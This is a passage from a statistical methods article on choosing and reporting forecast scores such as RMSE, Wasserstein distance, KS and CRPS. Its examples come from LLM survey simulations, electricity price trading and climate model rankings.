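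*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used the same survey but tested two small, older models. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) simulated 500 people from a long-running German household panel, using up to 766 earlier answers per person.

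We can use their results to estimate whether the twins beat a constant forecast, which gives the average answer for everyone. By the earlier decomposition, unbiased forecasts with spread ratio s and correlation ρ have an MSE 1 + s² − 2sρ times that of the constant forecast. The twins therefore have a lower MSE only if s is less than 2ρ, so twins that vary as much as real people (s = 1) need a correlation above 0.5.

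| Study and model | Correlation | Spread ratio | RMSE relative to forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suchecki and Florès, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Suchecki and Florès, GPT-5-mini | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| Wang, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.57–0.61 | 1.15 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Gemma 4 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Ministral 3 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

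The last column is approximate because it applies the formula to averages over many questions and ignores bias. The spread ratios for Suchecki and Florès are calculated from two variance measures in their paper. Even so, none of the models clearly beats a constant forecast on squared error, although that forecast requires knowing the real average.

Minimising squared error does not explain why these twins varied too little, because with correlations this low, the best spread for squared error would be narrower still. Suchecki and Florès estimate that the descriptions explain 19% of the variance in real people's answers. In Gemini's answers, the descriptions produced variance equal to 62% of the human variance. Gemini therefore exaggerated the differences between types of people while leaving out most of the differences among people of the same type. In Wang's study, by contrast, 95% of the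 variation within a country was random differences between runs. Those answers varied too little to match the population and were too noisy to predict individuals.

The German panel is the exception to the usual under-dispersion. Qwen 3's spread was almost exactly right on average, and its best version reached a correlation of 0.59, enough to beat a constant forecast if the spread ratio was near 1 there too. Many of the panel's questions concern work, housing and migration, which can largely be inferred from a person's other answers. Giving the models more of a person's earlier answers raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and correlation by about 0.22 on average. However, when Kinzinger and Hartmann gave Gemma 4 the original questions and answers instead of a written summary, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points but the spread ratio fell further below 1, from 0.91 to 0.85.

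### Changing the prompt, or asking for a distribution

Huang and Lee tested whether rewording a prompt could improve both kinds of score. On confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's weighted kappa by 0.046 on average but worsened its distributional fit, raising W1 by 0.036 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.066). Mean squared error also rose slightly, so the gain in kappa came from a change in the spread and average of the answers. For the other two models, the formal prompt with the respondent's party listed last improved W1.

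They also fitted a conventional statistical model using the same six facts about each respondent and tested it on people left out of the fitting. It had a lower W1 than all three language models on both questions. Its MAE was lower in five of the six comparisons and about equal in the sixth. Unlike the language models, it had to be fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question.

A pollster who needs only the population's answers can also ask the language model for a forecast distribution. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asking for distributions reproduced a group's spread of answers markedly better than asking for one answer per person. But when the benchmark scored those distributions against each respondent's real answer, the language models usually did worse than simple statistical baselines and at best tied with them.

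## Choosing scores and reporting them together

A pollster and a company choosing which customers to contact could start from the same simulated respondents and rightly prefer different models. In other fields too, which score should come first depends on what the forecast is for.

### Matching the score to the use

| Use | Leading score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each case has a cost that grows with the square of the error | RMSE | The conditional mean minimises the cost |
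| The cost grows in proportion to the error, equally in both directions | MAE | The median minimises the cost |
| Too little costs more than too much, or the reverse | Quantile (pinball) loss | A quantile minimises the cost |
| Totals, exceedance counts, simulated scenarios | W1 and KS | The result depends on which values occur, whichever case they belong to |
| A decision in each case that depends on the risk | CRPS, with a calibration check | The decision needs the probabilities for that case |

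Electricity trading usually belongs in the second or third row. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) argues that traders' costs and profits mostly depend linearly on prices, so linear scores represent their risks better than RMSE does.

The forecast with the lowest RMSE can be expensive to act on when forecasting too high and too low have different costs. Suppose an unsold loaf costs a baker 1 euro and a missed sale costs her 3. She minimizes her expected loss by baking the 75th percentile of demand, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, she should bake about 113 loaves, for an expected loss of 25 euros a day. Baking the mean, 100, which minimizes RMSE, would lose her 32 euros a day.

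A forecast gives an accurate plain total over all cases if its bias is small, and a small W1 ensures this because W1 is never smaller than the absolute bias. Other totals depend on the whole distribution. For example, the power in wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the wind blows at 4, 8 and 12 m/s on three days, a forecast of 8 m/s every day gets the average speed right but understates the energy by a third, because the average cubed speed is 512 in the forecast and 768 in the observations.

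KS is the largest error in the forecast share of cases above any threshold, but it can be small even when the forecasts fail badly at a particular threshold. In the earlier normal example, about 23 of every 1,000 outcomes exceed 2, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the shrunk forecasts, 0.6S, do. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, far below the KS of 0.12 (12 points). An analyst who knows the threshold should compare the two counts directly.

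Simulated scenarios also need realistic links between time steps. In *From electricity prices to profits* (2026), methods that used quantile regression gave fairly well-calibrated price distributions for each hour but missed the dependence between hours. Other methods that preserved this dependence forecast a battery's trading profit better.

The CRPS may not be enough for decisions about rare extremes. In *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, Redhead, Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary values dominate the average score, so large errors in the tails barely change it. They propose proper scores that concentrate on the tails.

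### Two equally accurate forecasts with different profits

Some decisions depend on a feature of the forecast that none of the standard scores measures. A battery owner makes money by buying electricity in a cheap hour and selling it in an expensive one, and has to choose both hours the day before. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) shows two forecasts of one day's 24 hourly prices, each with an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9. Trading on the first earns 24.68 euros, and trading on the second earns 0.16 euros.

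The first forecast's errors mostly have the same sign, so its price curve has roughly the right shape at the wrong height. The second forecast's errors vary from hour to hour, and the hours chosen from it have much less favourable prices. W1 and KS would not reliably identify the better forecast either, because they don't account for which hour each price belongs to.

Maciejowska and colleagues then compared 192 forecasts of German prices from 2020 to 2024. They calculated each score's rank correlation with profit across the forecasts, both for a battery that charges in one hour and for one that needs three.

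| Score | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| MAE | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| Daily rank correlation between forecast and actual prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price lost by choosing the wrong hours | −0.96 | −0.90 |

The last score is nearly a restatement of the profit, so its high correlation is unsurprising. The daily rank correlation is stronger evidence because it is a general measure of whether the forecast puts the hours in the right order. In 2024, the one-hour battery earned 102.57 euros per MWh with the best forecast and 83.38 with the worst, compared with 109.05 with perfect foresight.

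Lowering a forecast's error can even eliminate the profit from using it. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) gives a two-period example in which a battery trades only if the forecast price rise exceeds its costs of 4. The actual prices are 5 and 10, and the forecasts are 7 and 14. The forecast rise is 7, so the battery trades and earns 1. If the forecaster then applies a known price cap of 10, the second forecast drops to 10 and the MSE falls from 10 to 2. But the forecast rise is now only 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

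Other trading studies differ on how much accuracy matters. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the model with the best RMSE in nearly all years and markets did not produce better economic results. By contrast, *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) found that larger errors went with lower profits for batteries trading on intraday markets. That result concerns daily profits, so part of the link may come from some days being harder to forecast than others.

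A score built for one decision can also be risky outside it. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, used price distributions forecast by nine models to set the limits for a battery's buying and selling orders. Each day they traded on the model that had scored best over the previous 30 days. For almost every interval width, they earned more per MWh when they scored models by the share of days on which both orders would have gone through than when they used pinball loss. But a model could raise that share by widening its intervals, so this measure is no substitute for a proper score.

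### The minimum report

Whatever score leads, readers need enough numbers to see what the choice gave up. A minimum report for each model contains:

1. RMSE, next to that of a simple baseline on the same cases
2. Bias
3. Correlation with the outcomes
4. Spread ratio
5. W1 in the units of the data
6. KS
7. CRPS, if the model issues distributions

RMSE is easier to interpret relative to a baseline. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) divides each error score by that of a naive forecast over the same test period, and also divides RMSE by the average price. The first ratio is safer because the second becomes meaningless when the average is near zero, as can happen with winter temperatures in degrees Celsius.

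Bias and spread should be reported with W1 because W1 alone can't show which of them is wrong. *Ranking IPCC Model Performance Using the Wasserstein Distance* (Vissio, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) ranked 22 climate models on global temperature, global precipitation and Arctic sea ice. BCC-CSM1.1 came 7th on averages but 16th on Wasserstein distance, because its standard deviations were among the two worst. MPI-ESM-MR came 1st on standard deviation, 15th on averages and 8th on Wasserstein distance.

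The table gives the long-run scores of the two forecasters from the normal example. The last column gives the average distance that chance alone produces between two independent samples of 1,000 outcomes.

| | Baseline: always 0 | Shrunk: 0.6S | Full spread: S | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | – |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Correlation | undefined | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
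| Spread ratio | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| W1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.06 |
| KS | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.04 |
| CRPS | – | – | – | – |

The CRPS row is empty because these forecasters issue single numbers. An author could put these two sentences beneath the table:

The shrunk forecasts have a lower RMSE than the full-spread forecasts (0.80 against 0.89), but they vary only 60% as much as the outcomes and fit the outcome distribution worse (W1 0.32 against 0, KS 0.12 against 0). We recommend the shrunk forecasts for predicting individual cases and the full-spread forecasts for estimating how often outcomes pass a threshold.

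The first sentence gives both kinds of score together, so that anyone quoting the lower RMSE also quotes the worse distributional fit. The second sentence matches each model to a use. If two models nearly tie on the leading score, the tolerance-band rule of Green and colleagues is to choose the one that does better on the other score.

### Separating differences from noise

Even a perfect model has a W1 and a KS above zero on a finite test set, because two samples from the same distribution always differ a little. The size of that difference is the noise floor, and an analyst can estimate it from the outcomes alone:

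1. Draw two samples of outcomes, each as large as the test set. If there is only one set of outcomes, draw both samples from it at random, with replacement.
2. Compute W1 and KS between the two samples.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. Record the average distance and the distance that only 5% of the repeats exceed.
4. Compare each model's W1 and KS with these values.

For KS between two independent samples of n and m values, a formula gives the 5% threshold when the outcomes are continuous:

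KS threshold ≈ 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

With 1,000 values in each sample, the threshold is about 0.061, well below the shrunk forecaster's 0.12. W1 has no such general formula because its noise depends on the shape and units of the data. For normal outcomes and samples of 1,000, this noise averages about 0.06 standard deviations.

This floor is slightly too high for a model with skill, because its forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. An unusually warm test period raises both the average forecast and the average outcome, so the two samples differ less. For the full-spread forecaster, W1 would average about 0.05 on 1,000 cases.

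The record of outcomes can contain errors. Vissio and colleagues included a second reconstruction of past weather in their comparison. For global temperature and precipitation together, its distance from the reference data was 0.259, while the climate models' average distance was 0.149. Nearly all of the gap came from precipitation. If two records of the same weather differ by that much, small differences in how far models are from one of them mean little.

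To compare two models on RMSE, an analyst should take the difference in squared error for each case and average the differences. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) applies the standard version of this comparison, the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Pairing the errors by case helps because both models tend to do badly on the same cases. In the normal example, the average difference in squared error is 0.16. On 100 cases, its standard error is about 0.07 with pairing and 0.14 if the analyst treats the two sets of errors as independent, so only the paired comparison detects the difference.

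W1 and KS are not averages over cases, so they have no per-case differences, and the analyst resamples instead. This means drawing cases at random with replacement, keeping each outcome with both models' forecasts, then recomputing each model's distance and the difference between the two. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Each resample adds noise that inflates small distances, so for a model close to the noise floor, comparing its distance with the floor is more reliable than this interval.

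These calculations assume independent cases, but cases in a time series are rarely independent. Suppose normally distributed values each have a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps. A thousand such values estimate the average only as precisely as 111 independent ones. The 5% KS threshold for two series of this kind rises from 0.061 to roughly 0.15, so a KS of 0.12 would no longer exceed it.

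Block resampling deals with this problem by drawing whole stretches of time, such as weeks, instead of single cases, which preserves the dependence within each stretch. Blocks should be longer than the time over which values remain related, but the test period must also contain enough of them. A year of hourly data has 8,760 cases but only 52 weekly blocks. The same method gives a noise floor for dependent outcomes if the analyst draws both samples of outcomes in blocks.

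### Finding out why the fit is poor

A quantile plot is the simplest diagnostic. It plots each forecast against the outcome of the same rank. If the distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal. W1 is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal.

| Percentile | 1st | 10th | 50th | 90th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | −2.33 | −1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Shrunk forecasts | −1.40 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.40 |

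These points form a straight line with a slope of 0.6, which is the spread ratio. A bias would move the whole line up or down. Points that leave the diagonal only at the ends indicate a problem with the extremes.

Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, turn such a picture into numbers. They split W1 exactly into four parts: forecasts too high, too low, too spread out and not spread out enough. The method compares central intervals, such as the middle 50% of the forecasts and the middle 50% of the outcomes. Let L be the gap between the lower ends of the two intervals and U the gap between their upper ends, each measured as forecast minus outcome. Then

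- dispersion part = |U − L|, the difference in length
- shift part = 2 × the smaller of |L| and |U| if both gaps have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

The two parts add up to |L| + |U|. Each part's contribution to W1 is half its average over all central intervals, from the middle 0% to the middle 100%.

Suppose the shrunk forecaster also forecasts 0.5 too high. The middle 50% of outcomes lies between −0.67 and 0.67, and the middle 50% of her forecasts lies between 0.10 and 0.90. The lower ends differ by L = 0.77 and the upper ends by U = 0.23, so the shift part is 0.46 and the dispersion part is 0.54. For the middle 90%, her interval lies inside the outcomes' interval, so the whole gap counts as dispersion. Over all intervals, W1 is 0.54, of which 0.32 is dispersion and 0.22 is shift.

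The shift part, 0.22, is smaller than her bias of 0.5, but it equals the amount by which removing the bias would lower W1, from 0.54 to 0.32. Correcting only the spread would lower W1 to 0.50. Resin and colleagues applied their method to climate models' temperature extremes and found that most models were biased, some upward and others downward, and that most varied too much.

The same method splits the CRPS into a dispersion part and a penalty for misses. The dispersion part is the score the forecast would get if the outcome fell exactly on its median, and the penalty is the rest of the score, which comes from outcomes above or below the median. In the normal example, the informed forecaster's 0.451 consists of 0.187 for dispersion and 0.264 for misses. The overconfident forecaster's 0.488 consists of 0.093 for dispersion and 0.395 for misses. Her narrower distributions lower the dispersion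 part by 0.094, but her penalty for misses is 0.131 higher.

Target diagrams put several models on one plot. Both versions described by Yang and Chen show the bias on the vertical axis, and place a model on the left if its forecasts vary less than the outcomes and on the right if they vary more. They differ in the horizontal distance:

| | Horizontal distance from the centre | Total distance from the centre |
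|---|---|---|
| Target diagram | RMSE after removing the bias | RMSE |
| Wasserstein target diagram | W2 after removing the bias | W2 |

The shrunk forecaster with a bias of 0.5 is at (−0.80, 0.5) in the first diagram and (−0.40, 0.5) in the second. Plotting both shows how much of the error would remain if only the distribution mattered.

Both diagrams are misleading when the two standard deviations are exactly equal, because the formula for the horizontal axis then multiplies the distance by zero. The full-spread forecaster appears at the centre of both, as if she were perfect, although her RMSE is 0.89. In real data the standard deviations are never quite equal, and chance would put her at the far left or far right of the first diagram. Authors should print the RMSE and the spread ratio beside any point whose spread ratio is close to 1.

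The horizontal distance in the Wasserstein version also combines errors in spread with errors in shape. Yang and Chen compared a normal sample with a skewed reference sample from a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The normal sample was 0.46 to the left of the centre, almost entirely because its shape differed from the reference's. The Wasserstein version of Chen and colleagues' Taylor diagram separates the two errors by showing the standard deviation and the quantile correlation, but it leaves out the bias.

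### The rescaling test

A model with a low RMSE and a poor fit may only need more spread. The rescaling test multiplies each forecast's distance from the average forecast by σy/σf, which makes the spread ratio 1. The analyst should estimate this factor from earlier data. The new RMSE is

√(b² + 2σy²(1 − ρ))

Rescaling the shrunk forecaster's predictions to match the spread of the outcomes raises its RMSE from 0.80 to 0.89, or 12%, and lowers W1 from 0.32 to 0. The author can report the 12% as the increase in error from restoring the missing spread.

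The results are less clear-cut for the four cloud models that Chen and colleagues compared. The figures after rescaling follow from their published correlations, and all scores exclude bias.

| Model | RMSE | RMSE rescaled | W2 | W2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.09 | 5.4 | 2.79 | 2.4 |
| Boosting model, regional data | 6.51 | 7.4 | 4.65 | 3.9 |
| Boosting model, all data | 6.75 | 7.9 | 5.80 | 6.1 |
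| Linear regression | 7.00 | 7.9 | 6.94 | 7.6 |

Rescaling improves the fit of the first two models but worsens that of the other two, whose forecasts have the wrong shape as well as too little spread. After rescaling, those two also have a higher RMSE than the 7.6 from always forecasting the average. Their RMSE was lower before rescaling partly because their forecasts stayed close to the average.

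Once all the models have the same spread, RMSE ranks them by correlation alone, provided none is biased. The test therefore also shows whether a model leads because its forecasts track individual outcomes more closely or because they vary less. If stretching produces impossible values such as negative rainfall, it is better to restore the distribution by replacing each forecast with the past outcome of the same rank.

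### Errors to avoid

Choosing the score after seeing the results lets an author pick the winner. In Gneiting's simulation, each of the three forecasters won on a different score. The statistician won on squared error, and the pessimist won on absolute error. Even the optimist won on relative error, which divides each error by the forecast, with 0.87 against the statistician's 0.97. Authors can prevent this by naming the main score and the quantity they want forecast before anyone issues a forecast.

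Adding RMSE and KS makes the ranking depend on the units of the outcomes. If the outcomes in the normal example are in centimetres, the shrunk forecaster's total is 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92, and the full-spread forecaster ranks first with 0.89. In millimetres, the totals are 8.12 and 8.94, and the shrunk forecaster ranks first. Dividing RMSE by the standard deviation of the outcomes removes the units, but the sum still gives accuracy and fit relative weights that no user has chosen.

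Pooling series of different scales can hide a lack of skill within each series. Suppose one shop sells about 10 items a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and another sells about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. A model that forecasts each shop's average every day has a pooled spread ratio of 0.99 and a pooled correlation of 0.99, even though its forecast for each shop never changes. Pooling forecast horizons can also hide opposite faults. If the outcomes vary equally at both horizons, spread ratios of 1.25 for tomorrow and 0.66 for next month combine to 1.00. Authors should compute the scores for each series and horizon before summarising them.

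Comparing KS values from test sets of different sizes can make a perfect model look as bad as a poor one. Between two independent samples from the same distribution, KS averages 0.12 with 100 values in each, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. A perfect model tested on 100 cases could therefore have the same KS as the shrunk forecaster, whose KS would remain 0.12 however large its test set. To avoid this, researchers can score all models on the same cases, or draw equal numbers of cases from each test set, and report the noise floor beside the result.
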